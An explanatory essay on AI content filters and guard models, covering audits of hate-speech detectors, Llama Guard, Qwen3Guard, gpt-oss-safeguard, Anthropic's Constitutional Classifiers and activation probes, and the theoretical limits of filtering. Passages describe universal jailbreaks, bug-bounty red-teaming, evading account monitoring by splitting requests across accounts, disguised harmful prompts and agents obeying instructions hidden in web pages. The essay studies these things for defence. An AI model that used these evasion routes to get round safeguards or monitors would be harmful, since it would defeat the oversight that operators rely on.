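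Audits can show an operator which groups a filter treats worst, though they don't fix the filter. Chance and Chang argue that companies should run audits before deployment, since overall accuracy can hide this unequal treatment. *Lost in Moderation* describes an audit method that only requires sending texts to a service and recording the results, so even a customer who rents a filter can use it.

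The main practical difficulty is that an audit needs many texts. If a filter wrongly flags 9 of 300 acceptable texts about a group, the estimated false positive rate is 3%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 1.6% to 5.6%. An operator would need far more texts to tell whether the filter treats two groups differently, unless the difference between their rates is large.

Appeals come too late to prevent a wrong block, and few AI companies let users appeal a single blocked answer. If a filter wrongly blocks one group three times as often as others, members of that group also have to appeal three times as often to get the same service. Still, successful appeals give the operator confirmed false alarms, which it can sort by subject and use to retrain the classifier.

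Chance and Chang recommend sending cases that depend on context to human reviewers. This suits a social media platform better than a chatbot, and Proebsting and colleagues doubt that it is practical for generated text. They suggest considering users' own preferences instead. On a social media platform, a setting that allowed the n-word would expose Black users to attacks as well as reclaimed uses, but that risk is smaller in a private writing tool.

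## How do filters built for language models differ from reused detectors?

A reused hate-speech detector learned from human comments, usually reads one text at a time, and applies rules fixed during training. Filters built for language models can learn from chatbot traffic, read the question along with the answer, and take their rules from a written policy. Some of the newest also use the chatbot's internal calculations. Most of these changes make a filter more flexible or harder to fool, but several need a lot of computing power, and a small detector is still the better choice for some jobs.

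### Training on a model's own traffic

OpenAI found early on that classifiers trained on public data did badly on text from its customers. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company built the classifier behind its moderation service. The public examples were mostly short and often came from Wikipedia or Twitter, while customers' text was usually much longer and often included worked examples for the model to imitate. One version of the classifier gave high hate scores to text containing "#", probably because so many of its hateful training examples were tweets.

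Labelling real traffic would help, but only 0.17% of randomly chosen samples were hateful. The researchers therefore used active learning, in which the current classifier helps to choose the texts that people label next. They combined random samples with texts that the classifier scored highly and texts it classified with the least confidence. Of the texts chosen this way, 3.09% were hateful, about 18 times the rate in random samples.

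The table compares three versions of the classifier on real traffic, again by area under the precision-recall curve, where higher is better.

| Training data | Hate | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| About 90,000 public examples | 0.417 | 0.063 |
| The same, plus 69,000 synthetic examples | 0.551 | 0.086 |
| All of these, plus 60,000 labelled samples of traffic | 0.843 | 0.621 |

The synthetic examples and the traffic samples were similar in number, but the traffic samples improved hate detection more than twice as much. This is the best direct evidence that a filter needs examples from the setting where it will be used.

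The synthetic examples had the narrower purpose of reducing bias, because an earlier version of the classifier had rated the words "black women" as hateful. The researchers filled sentences such as "[subject] is selfish" with either an identity group, which made the sentence hateful, or an object such as a black blanket, which made it safe. From these examples, the classifier could learn that neither the identity word nor the insult is enough by itself to make a sentence hateful. This reduced the bias but didn't remove it. Adding many unchecked machine-written examples made the classifier worse.

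A company with a new chatbot has little or no labelled traffic to train a filter on. Markov and colleagues also tried a training method that uses unlabelled traffic to make the classifier rely less on features peculiar to public data. The method raised the hate score from 0.417 to 0.491 when only public labels were available, but lowered it slightly once there was labelled traffic.

A filter trained on traffic still needs definitions that match those of the task it is used for. On hateful text labelled by OpenAI's rules, OpenAI's classifier scored 0.80 and Perspective scored 0.69. On Jigsaw's toxic comments, Perspective scored 0.98 and OpenAI's classifier scored 0.93. OpenAI's classifier also scored higher on two sources it had not trained on, but only by 0.05 on hateful tweets and 0.03 on Stormfront posts.

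OpenAI has since replaced this classifier with one that covers thirteen categories instead of eight. The replacement isn't clearly better at recognising hate speech written by a model, since both versions had the same F1 score on the original HateBench texts.

### Guard models that read the conversation

Meta built the first Llama Guard because it considered moderation services a reasonable starting point but a poor fit for chatbots. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Llama Guard* that these services judged users and chatbots in the same way, enforced a fixed policy, didn't let customers retrain them, and relied on small models. The complaint about retraining applies to hosted services such as Perspective, but not to open detectors such as TweetHate.

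Llama Guard can judge a user's question and a chatbot's answer separately. In an example from the paper, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the chatbot tells them to steal one from a zoo. Llama Guard should classify the question as safe and the answer as unsafe. It reads both, but its instructions specify which one to judge. Reading the question also helps it judge answers such as "Yes, all of them", which are hateful only in light of the question. A guard model can use this context without marking a polite refusal unsafe just because the user's question was.

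Each time it runs, Llama Guard receives a list of forbidden categories, the conversation, an instruction to judge either the user or the chatbot, and the required format for its verdict. The first word of its output is "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability it assigns to that word serves as a score, so an operator can still set a threshold.

Meta trained its filter on about three-quarters of 13,997 labelled prompts and responses, far fewer than OpenAI's 219,000 examples. Fewer examples were probably enough because the filter started from a general language model, which could already interpret much of the text. To make the filter follow whatever list of categories it received, the researchers sometimes deleted the violated category from an example's list and changed the example's label to "safe". An operator can therefore switch off a category by removing it from the list.

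Later guard models differ greatly in accuracy. Alibaba's Qwen team compared several in its *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). The table shows average F1 scores on seven English test sets for prompts and seven for responses. The Qwen3Guard averages are calculated from the report's strict-mode results.

| Guard model | Parameters | Prompts | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 0.79 | 0.71 |
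| ShieldGemma | 27 billion | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 7 billion | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3Guard, smallest version | 0.6 billion | 0.85 | 0.82 |

The smallest Qwen3Guard model did better than a ShieldGemma model 45 times its size, so a larger filter isn't necessarily better. Training data probably matters more. Qwen3Guard was trained on 1.19 million examples, including pairs such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", which discourage the filter from treating an ordinary word like "make" as dangerous. Some of ShieldGemma's low scores may also reflect differences between its policy and the rules used to label the test data.

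Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for content that some operators would allow and others would block. Operators can treat this content as unsafe by using strict mode or as safe by using loose mode. To find examples, its developers trained a stricter and a more permissive version of the filter and collected the texts that the two versions labeled differently.

Qwen3Guard's scores depend heavily on the choice of mode. The largest model scored 0.91 in strict mode and 0.76 in loose mode on the Aegis prompts, but 0.69 in strict mode and 0.83 in loose mode on the ToxicChat prompts. The published averages use whichever mode did better on each test, which an operator with unlabelled traffic can't do. With a single mode throughout, the largest model's average on prompts falls from 0.90 to 0.86, slightly below PolyGuard-Qwen. The smallest model still leads the other companies' guards on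 responses when held to one mode.

Built-in categories can still be a poor fit. Qwen3Guard puts hate speech under "unethical acts", together with insults, defamation and some misinformation. A newspaper that wanted to block only hate speech would have to separate it from the rest in some other way.

### Filters that read a written policy

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, an open model for operators who want to write their own rules. It takes a policy along with the text, reasons about how the policy applies, and classifies the text. Llama Guard can also accept new categories, but Meta trained it mainly on the company's own list of categories.

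OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends dividing a policy into instructions, definitions, criteria for what is forbidden and allowed, and borderline examples. The table shows how the newspaper might write one hate-speech rule and later revise it. A real policy should have more examples, since OpenAI suggests four to six.

| Part of the policy | First version | Revision |
|---|---|---|
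| Instruction | Return 1 if the chatbot's answer breaks this rule and 0 if it does not. | None |
| Definition | A protected group shares a race, religion, nationality, disability, sex or sexual orientation. | Add "or immigration status". |
| Forbidden | Comparing a protected group to animals, vermin or disease. | None |
| Allowed | Quoting such a comparison in order to report or criticise it. | Add "or giving it to a character in a fictional scene". |
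| Examples | "People of that faith are rats": 1. "The mayor apologised for calling them rats": 0. | Add "Immigrants are vermin": 1. Add a bigoted landlord's speech in a novel: 0. |

Under the first version, the filter might pass "Immigrants are vermin" because the definition doesn't mention immigrants, or block it as an attack on nationality. The revised definition removes this ambiguity and takes effect with the next message. To make the same change to a trained classifier, the newspaper would have to collect and label examples about immigrants and then retrain it.

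The exception for fiction is just as easy to add, but it brings back the problem of the man who falsely claims to be writing a novel. A written policy lets the newspaper change its rules quickly, but the newspaper still has to decide what those rules should be.

The filter can also name the rule it applied and give a short reason. One of OpenAI's sample outputs explains that a text is dehumanising because it compares a protected class to animals. Such explanations could help users who now get only a general notice that they broke a policy. However, OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) warns that the model's reasoning can contain invented material that doesn't reflect the policy, so a reviewer should check the reason against the text.

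Reading a policy and reasoning about it takes time. OpenAI says the model can handle a policy of about 10,000 tokens, but early tests suggest 400 to 600 works best. Suppose the policy has 500 tokens and the chatbot's answer has 300. The filter reads all 800 tokens and may write 200 tokens of reasoning before it gives a verdict. A small classifier reads only the 300-token answer and produces a score without writing any reasoning first.

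The models are also large. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, the smaller version has 21 billion parameters and uses 3.6 billion for each token, while the larger has 117 billion and uses 5.1 billion. OpenAI runs a related internal model, Safety Reasoner, on its own products. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* reports that safety reasoning accounted for as much as 16% of all computing power in some launches. To limit this computation in areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small classifiers, like those in its moderation service, to decide which content Safety Reasoner should check. It sometimes runs this slower check in the background so that users don't have to wait.

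Inconsistency is another drawback. OpenAI gave the models several policies at once and counted a text as correct only if every verdict matched the label. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard succeeded on 46.3% of texts, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5 with reasoning and 52.2% for Safety Reasoner. Accuracy on each policy is higher, since one wrong verdict fails the whole text. If each text came with ten policies and errors were independent, 46.3% would correspond to about 93% accuracy on each policy. But OpenAI also found that adding policies to a prompt slightly reduces accuracy, so a new rule about harassment could change verdicts on hate speech.

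The filter that reads a written policy is no more accurate than a good guard model. On the test set that OpenAI released with its 2022 paper, both versions of gpt-oss-safeguard had an F1 score of 0.83. The Qwen team's tests gave 0.82 for a nine-billion-parameter ShieldGemma and 0.81 for the largest Qwen3Guard in loose mode. OpenAI and the Qwen team ran their tests differently, so these gaps are too small to rank the models. OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can do better than gpt-oss-safeguard.

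Small changes in wording can also have unexpected effects. In the study of reclaimed slurs, adding definitions improved some models' results and worsened others'. The newspaper should therefore keep a set of labelled answers and test the filter on them again after every edit. OpenAI advises against vague words such as "generally" and recommends stating which rule takes precedence when two conflict.

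### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic also starts from written rules but uses them to train a classifier. The classifier then doesn't have to reason through a policy for every message, though any change to the rules requires retraining.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) designed the system in *Constitutional Classifiers* to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They were most concerned about universal jailbreaks, methods that get past a chatbot's defences on nearly every question in a dangerous subject. Someone who gets past the defences once may learn one fact, but making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice would need reliable help with most of them.

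The researchers began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemistry, the permitted list included explaining high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals. The forbidden list included acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals. The permitted list matters because a classifier trained only on dangerous examples of chemistry might learn to block the whole subject.

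A language model without the usual safety training then wrote questions and answers for every category on both lists. The researchers translated and rephrased these to produce more examples, and used another model to generate attempts to evade the filter. They also added ordinary, harmless text to reduce false alarms.

They trained two classifiers on this material. The input classifier reads the prompt. The output classifier reads the answer one token at a time and estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer.

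Because the system can't undo a stop, the training used the highest estimate so far as well as the current one. If the estimates for a harmless answer run 0.1, 0.8, 0.2, a threshold of 0.7 would stop it at the second token, even though the third estimate is low. Training on the highest estimate penalises such spikes.

#### Results of the first version

Anthropic tested two systems, and their results are easy to confuse. It invited 405 people to attack the first, a prototype, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively participated, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more in total. None of them got the prototype to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model. But it also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which was too much for practical use.

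The second system was practical. It refused 19 more conversations in a sample of 5,000 real ones, an increase of 0.38 percentage points, and raised computing costs by 23.7%. The increase in refusals was more noticeable on chemistry questions. In automated tests, the system cut the share of successful attacks from 86% to less than 5%. This version did not undergo thousands of hours of human attacks, so the human testing and the small increases in refusals and computing costs come from different systems.

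The two classifiers stopped more attacks together than either did alone. On a sample of prompts from the human testing, attacks on a safety-trained model succeeded about 14% of the time. The input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding the output classifier reduced it to 0.5%.

The testing also exposed an ordinary engineering mistake in the software around the output classifier. For a time, users could receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

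Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* mentions one universal jailbreak found in a bug bounty, a programme that pays people to report weaknesses. Sharma and colleagues reported no universal jailbreaks, so this one was presumably found in later testing.

### Reading the whole exchange and the model's internal activity

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addressed a weakness in using two separate classifiers, which is that some answers look harmless until one reads the question. It replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which first checks the prompt and then reads the answer together with the prompt. Llama Guard made the same improvement over older detectors, and the exchange classifier applies it while the model is still writing the answer.

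The exchange classifier took 50% more compute to run than a rebuilt version of the 2025 design. To offset this, the researchers had a smaller classifier check all traffic and pass about 10% of it to a larger one. With newer models and other efficiencies, this two-stage system cut compute by a factor of 5.4 compared with the exchange classifier alone.

They then replaced the small first-stage classifier with a linear probe. As a language model processes each token, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, which represent the text so far. The model normally discards them when it no longer needs them. A probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

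z = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

Here the a's are activations, the w's are weights and b is a constant. The probe converts z into a probability of harm with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), so a z of 0 means 50% and a z of 3 means about 95%.

A probe needs very little computation because it reuses what the chatbot has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about eight billion operations per token, roughly 20,000 times as many.

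Simple probes gave poor results at first, but two changes to training helped. The first was to average z over 16 tokens, so that one odd word couldn't stop an answer. The second was to give more weight to the tokens at which the probe was most confident of harm, so that it wasn't penalised for treating the harmless opening of a dangerous answer as harmless. With ordinary training, if two answers shared an opening paragraph and only one later became dangerous, the probe would be pushed towards a 50% probability of harm throughout that paragraph, because half of the answers that begin this way are labelled harmful.

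In the final system, the probe checks everything and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from a small Claude model. The decision on those exchanges combines both scores:

z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

Combining the probe with the small classifier works well because they make different mistakes. In tests, the small classifier's scores correlated less with the probe's than with another external classifier's.

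The table compares the four systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of the eight test questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt 2025 design | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
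| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system costs about 40 times less than the exchange classifier, the most expensive of the four, and about 29 times less than the rebuilt 2025 design. Anthropic estimates that it adds about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

The refusal rate of 0.05%, or about 500 per million requests, comes from a month when the filter scored real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic without acting on it. Anthropic describes this as an 87% reduction from the original 0.38%, but the two figures come from different systems and different traffic. Compared with the rebuilt 2025 design, which refused 0.073%, the reduction is about a third. The final system also refused slightly more than the two intermediate ones.

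In an estimated 1,736 hours of testing, people found one high-risk vulnerability in the final system and no universal jailbreak. This was the lowest discovery rate of the four systems, but it is based on a single vulnerability. If the final system were only as strong as the rebuilt 2025 design, testers would be expected to find about 3.7 vulnerabilities in the same number of attempts, and would find one or none about 12% of the time. The result therefore suggests, but does not establish, that the final system is stronger. Expert testers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system that had no probe, although this took considerable effort and automated tools.

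Like PPLM, a probe needs access to the model's internal state, so a newspaper that uses a chatbot through an API would usually have to rely on an external classifier.

### Filters on the newest models

A precise filter that takes little compute doesn't necessarily lead a company to block less. Anthropic used much broader classifiers when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic (2026) describes Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of one model. Fable 5, the one for general use, has additional safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. According to Natural 20's *Mythos 5 just got released*, Anthropic said that on average fewer than 5% of Fable sessions fell back to a less capable model.

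This figure can't be compared directly with the 0.05% refusal rate, because one session can contain many requests and a fallback isn't a refusal. Still, the filter clearly interrupted far more people. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, defended the choice in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, arguing that the realistic alternative to occasional fallbacks was to give everyone the weaker model all the time. His argument is persuasive for most users, but not for biologists, because the launch version nearly always sent their questions to the weaker model.

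For the August 2026 revision of its biology classifier, Anthropic rewrote the constitution and retrained the classifier, which took several weeks. Fable 5 could then answer many more everyday questions, such as what a laboratory result means, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model. The newspaper could make a comparable change to a written policy in an afternoon, but it would then have to test the change itself.

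Anthropic has also changed its cybersecurity safeguards. According to the system card for Fable 5.1, a later version, they are designed to block the same risky exchanges as before but now allow vulnerability discovery, the search for flaws in software. A classifier that only recognised the topic of hacking couldn't tell finding a flaw from exploiting it, because discussions of the two use much the same vocabulary.

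OpenAI has concluded that its Astra model meets the company's "critical" threshold for cyber capability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* names malicious users as one of two routes to severe harm that its safeguards must cover.

Outsiders know more about what these filters block than about how they work, partly because publishing the details could help attackers. Sharma and colleagues, for example, omitted some details for this reason.

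The most elaborate filters target dangerous capabilities rather than hate speech, and Anthropic's published tests of Constitutional Classifiers concerned weapons. A company could write a constitution for hate speech, but the resulting filter might work less well. Specialists can largely agree on which steps in making a weapon are dangerous, whereas annotators from the affected communities barely agreed on when a slur was reclaimed. The synthetic examples would also reflect how the model that generated them depicts hate speech.

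### When a small detector is the better choice

A small reused detector makes sense when its definition matches the operator's policy, the rules rarely change, and a miss does limited harm. The newspaper's chatbot may be such a case because it answers questions about the news, few readers will spend days trying to make it say something hateful, and the newspaper's moderators already know how the detector behaves.

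Reused detectors take much less compute than most guard models. A model needs roughly two operations per parameter for each token it processes, so a detector with 100 million parameters needs about 0.2 billion operations per token, while a guard model with eight billion needs 16 billion, or 80 times as many. The smallest Qwen3Guard needs only about six times as many as the detector. An operator that has enough compute to run it should test both on its own model's answers before choosing the reused detector.

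Language can limit the choice of filter. François and colleagues found that filters for open models mostly handled English text from chatbots. Qwen3Guard supports 119 languages and dialects, but a detector trained on local comments may recognize more of the insults and coded terms that people use in one country. Only a test on local examples can show which is better.

A company with some labelled answers can also train its own small detector. Google recommends this for policies that ready-made services don't support, and its Gemma example needed only a few hundred comments. The detector still has fixed rules, but the company sets them, and nobody else can change or withdraw the detector.

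The reused detector can also serve as a first stage. The newspaper could set a low threshold, let the detector pass most answers, and send the rest to gpt-oss-safeguard with the written rule. If the detector flags a harmless article about a gay couple, the second filter can let it through, and the reader notices only a short delay. But the second filter doesn't check answers that the detector passed. If the detector flags only 60% of politely worded hateful answers, the whole system can't catch more than 60% of them, however good the second filter is. The newspaper should therefore test the detector on such answers before putting it first, and send a random sample of passed answers to the second filter to find out what the detector misses.

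## What lies outside a filter's reach?

Some harms get past a filter because its classifier is poor, but others would get past any classifier. A useful test is whether a careful person with the same text and unlimited time would judge it correctly. Such a person would see that a remark about melanin and human worth is racist, so better training could fix a detector that misses it. But nobody could tell from a request for a woman's home address whether it came from an old friend or a stalker. Limits of this second kind come from what information the filter receives, what its operator asks it to do, and whether anyone runs it at all.

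### Models that anyone can run

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it without a filter. If someone does this to write racist leaflets, a better filter wouldn't stop them, because it would never receive their text.

Hosting companies can close part of this gap. Large models need expensive hardware, so some users rent access from a host, which can filter their traffic. Ansari, who rated twenty ways to govern AI systems in use, concludes that a platform's external controls can keep working after a customer retrains the model, while safeguards inside the model don't. Fifteen of the twenty rely on technology already in commercial use. But Ansari considers them adequate only if the company running the model cooperates and the user's abilities are low to medium. None is considered adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. These are mostly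 one researcher's judgements, although a second rater checked seven of the mechanisms and agreed on five.

Developers can also change the model itself. Training it to refuse harmful requests stops casual misuse, but further training can undo this. Ji and colleagues cite research suggesting that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when people don't intend it to. Removing dangerous material from the training data should last longer, because anyone who wanted the knowledge back would have to supply it. Removal works better for rare technical knowledge than for hate speech, since a model can assemble "Immigrants are vermin" from ordinary words.

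Open models also reduce the value of filters on closed ones. If a free model can write the leaflet equally well, the man loses only the time it takes to switch when a commercial chatbot refuses. A filter on a closed model prevents the most harm when no open model can do the same task.

### Who is asking, and why

If the old friend and the stalker use the same words, any classifier gives their requests the same score. Answers have the same problem. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* notes that the same response can support a person in one context and harm someone in another. For example, "It's probably just stress" may calm an anxious student but keep someone having a heart attack from calling an ambulance.

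A company can get some of the missing information by verifying its users. Suppose one in 1,000 people who ask a certain question about toxins intends harm, compared with one in 100,000 verified toxicologists who ask it. Suppose also that helping a poisoner is 10,000 times as bad as wrongly refusing someone else. By the threshold formula given earlier, the company should refuse when the probability of harm is above 1 / 10,001, or about 0.01%. It should refuse the general public (0.1%) and answer the toxicologists (0.001%), even though both send the same request.

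Verifying users' identities gives only weak evidence of what they will do. It also favours people with an employer to vouch for them over students and independent researchers. Ansari describes a proposal for cloud companies to check the identity of customers who develop advanced AI, much as banks check theirs. Such checks are harder for everyday use of a model, because the operator receives a huge number of small requests, many of them from software. Limiting verification to a few specialist subjects would avoid much of this work.

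### Harm spread over many exchanges

Suppose a fraudster who targets pensioners asks a chatbot on Monday to write an affectionate message from a grandson, on Tuesday what emergency hospital treatment abroad usually costs, and on Wednesday how bank transfers work. Each request has obvious innocent uses, so a filter that checks one exchange at a time has no basis for blocking any of them.

Monitoring by account can combine weak evidence from several requests. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to a fraudster, and fraudsters make requests like these 1.5 times as often as other people. One such request raises the probability of fraud to only 0.015%. If each request is independent evidence, twenty of them multiply the odds by 1.5^20, or about 3,300, which raises the probability to about 25%. That would justify a closer look, but three-quarters of the accounts with this history would still belong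 to innocent people.

The drawback is that reviewers would read those people's private conversations. Ansari points out that monitoring individual requests affects users' privacy much more directly than monitoring the training of models, and that the law on monitoring requests is underdeveloped. The operator also has to store conversations for as long as it wants to be able to connect them. Even then, a fraudster who splits the twenty requests evenly among four accounts leaves each account with a probability of only about 0.08%.

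Harm can also build up within one conversation without anyone planning it. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails* gives the example of a mental-health assistant that is told to recommend professional help but fails to do so when signs of danger accumulate over several turns. The paper's system, Grounded Observer, uses a second model to check each proposed action against written limits in light of the interaction so far. It can reject the action, ask for another or redirect the conversation. The researchers used it for small talk, autism therapy at home and calming students in schools. They don't claim a formal guarantee, partly because social norms are hard to turn into precise rules. This kind of monitoring can work within a single conversation, so it intrudes less than keeping a history of each account.

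### Harms that exist only in the aggregate

Suppose a company's managers use a chatbot to write reference letters, and it describes 40% of the men but only 30% of equally qualified women as "brilliant". The other letters say "reliable and hard-working", which is unobjectionable in any single letter. A filter that checks each letter separately could classify them all correctly and still miss the discrimination. Similarly, a chatbot could put one party's arguments first in most of its answers about politics, even if each answer were accurate and fair on its own.

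The company can detect such a slant by comparing large samples. With 1,000 letters about men and 1,000 about women, a gap of ten percentage points would be nearly five times its standard error (a measure of how much the gap would vary by chance), so chance would be a very unlikely explanation. With 20 letters about each, the same gap would be smaller than its standard error. A single manager would therefore be unlikely to notice the slant.

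Once the company has found the slant, it can retrain the model or change its instructions. Blocking individual letters wouldn't help, because none of them is wrong. A filter could help if it judged whole batches, as Hao and colleagues' rule for varied pictures does, but most chatbots write one answer at a time.

### Agents and their actions

An agent can do harm with a command that looks routine. Suppose a user asks an agent to free up disk space, and the agent deletes a folder called "accounts_old". The command is the same whether the folder contains duplicates or the only copy of the company's accounts. A line of code that sends a customer list to another server may be part of a backup or a theft. To classify these actions, a filter needs information about what the folder contains or who controls the server.

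Permissions limit the damage without requiring anyone to interpret the command. The operator can stop the agent from deleting files, or require a person's approval first. This works whether the agent made a mistake or followed an instruction hidden in a web page. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails* describes a similar technique in robotics called shielding, which prevents certain actions whatever the robot's control program chooses. But an agent that keeps asking for approval saves less time, and people who receive hundreds of requests a day may start approving them without reading them.

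Permissions don't help when the agent needs the dangerous ability for its job. An agent that answers customers' emails has to be able to send replies, so it could send one customer's details to another. A check on the email tool could look up whose details the message contains and confirm that they belong to the recipient. It would catch a mistake that a filter reading only the message would miss.

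### The choice of policy

A filter enforces a policy but can't establish that the policy is right. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, makes this point about input and output filters and several other safety methods. Accuracy scores can't establish it either, because they measure agreement with labels that people assigned by applying the policy. If a state forbids criticism of the government, a filter with higher recall suppresses more of that criticism.

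Ji and colleagues note that people legitimately disagree about whether an output is harmful, and that the definition of harm may depend on where a company uses the model. Every operator still has to choose some rules, and a written policy at least gives people something specific to challenge, but only if the operator publishes it in enough detail. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues found that most companies' hate-speech rules were vague.

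### What theory shows

Even when the policy is clear, there are models that no fast external filter can make completely safe. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves this for input filters that run significantly faster than the model and cannot see its internal workings. For some models, an attacker can write prompts that produce harmful answers but that no such filter can distinguish from innocent prompts. The speed condition is realistic because operators want filters to use little compute. A filter as powerful as the model would also raise the question of how to make the filter itself safe.

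The researchers acknowledge that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way, but argue that weaknesses in cryptography have often seemed artificial until someone exploited them. They cite the theft of more than $60 million in a 2016 attack on Ethereum, a blockchain platform. This history is a reason to take the theorem seriously, but the theorem doesn't show how often attacks on today's chatbots succeed.

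Another theorem by Ball and colleagues covers output filters, including some that use more computing power than the model. It is less relevant to hate speech. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) explains that the proof constructs a new measure of harm as well as a new model. The theorem therefore shows that some possible harms are undetectable, but it does not show that insults or dangerous recipes are among them. Ball and colleagues themselves say that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise.

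Both theorems assume that time-lock puzzles exist, which nobody has proved. These puzzles are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve, even with many processors working at once. The standard kind is secure only if no one can quickly factor a very large number, and *Physical Time-Lock Puzzles* (2026) says that any shortcut amounts to factoring that number. RSA, a widely used encryption system, also depends on factoring being hard.

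This assumption still looked sound in early December 2026. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that rumours that AI had broken RSA were false. Two days after Anthropic published its research on encryption, American security agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in use. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat and that RSA remained unaffected.

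A large quantum computer would break the standard puzzles. Ball and colleagues mention newer ones based on a version of learning with errors (LWE), a problem that cryptographers hope quantum computers can't solve efficiently. Anthropic's research included a quantum algorithm for structured versions of LWE. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, writes that these versions no longer count as hard for quantum computers, although the algorithm is impractical and the general version apparently remains hard. The newer puzzles may therefore lose their protection against quantum computers if they rely on a structured version.

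In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a claim about how long certain logic problems take to solve, but the theorems don't assume it. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) also notes that the new algorithm doesn't extend to every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check.

Ball and colleagues have related results that would hold even if time-lock puzzles failed. These need only the standard assumption that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, or that public-key encryption does. They apply to more powerful input filters, but only when the model cooperates with the attacker.

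Filters also have a limit that greater speed can't remove. No program can correctly determine, for every possible piece of code, whether running it would ever delete a file. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) applies this kind of result to policies about what an output means or does. If a policy is undecidable in this sense and the model can produce any text, every filter judges infinitely many outputs wrongly. Those outputs could still be a tiny share of what the model writes in practice, and according to the paper, its proof doesn't show that guardrails are ineffective. But a law requiring a model never to produce content that violates such a policy would be impossible to comply with. The EU's requirement for "reasonable and adequate" safeguards avoids this problem.

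The theorem about fast input filters doesn't apply to probes like those in Anthropic's newest classifiers, because these probes read the model's internal activity. This is a reason to develop them further, but it doesn't guarantee that they catch everything.

### Raising the cost of misuse

Defenders of filters reply that a filter can be worth running even without a guarantee, because it makes misuse slower, harder and riskier. An experiment in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) supports both sides. The researchers gave several models prompts that presented harmful cybersecurity requests as harmless, and varied how many queries simple filters could make before accepting an answer. The share of harmful answers fell as the limit rose from one query to 16, then levelled off and remained above zero even at 64. One of the filters mainly scored wording,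 so the results are weak evidence of how low a modern guard model could bring the rate.

A filter with known gaps can still stop most attackers if the operator also restricts accounts. Suppose a dangerous project needs help with ten steps, the filter blocks 90% of requests for each step, and the operator closes the account after 5% of blocked requests. If attempts are independent, the user's chance of getting an answer to one step before losing the account is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05), or 69%. The chance of getting answers to all ten is 0.69^10, or about 2.4%. Without account closures, a patient user would eventually get all ten answers.

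A universal jailbreak, which would probably work for all ten steps, undermines this calculation, as does an attacker's ability to open new accounts easily. BlueDot warns that for very powerful models a single successful jailbreak could be catastrophic. Stopping 97.6% of attackers is therefore little reassurance to the operator of such a model. The defenders' argument is much stronger for hate speech, because each blocked answer prevents a little harm regardless of what else gets through.
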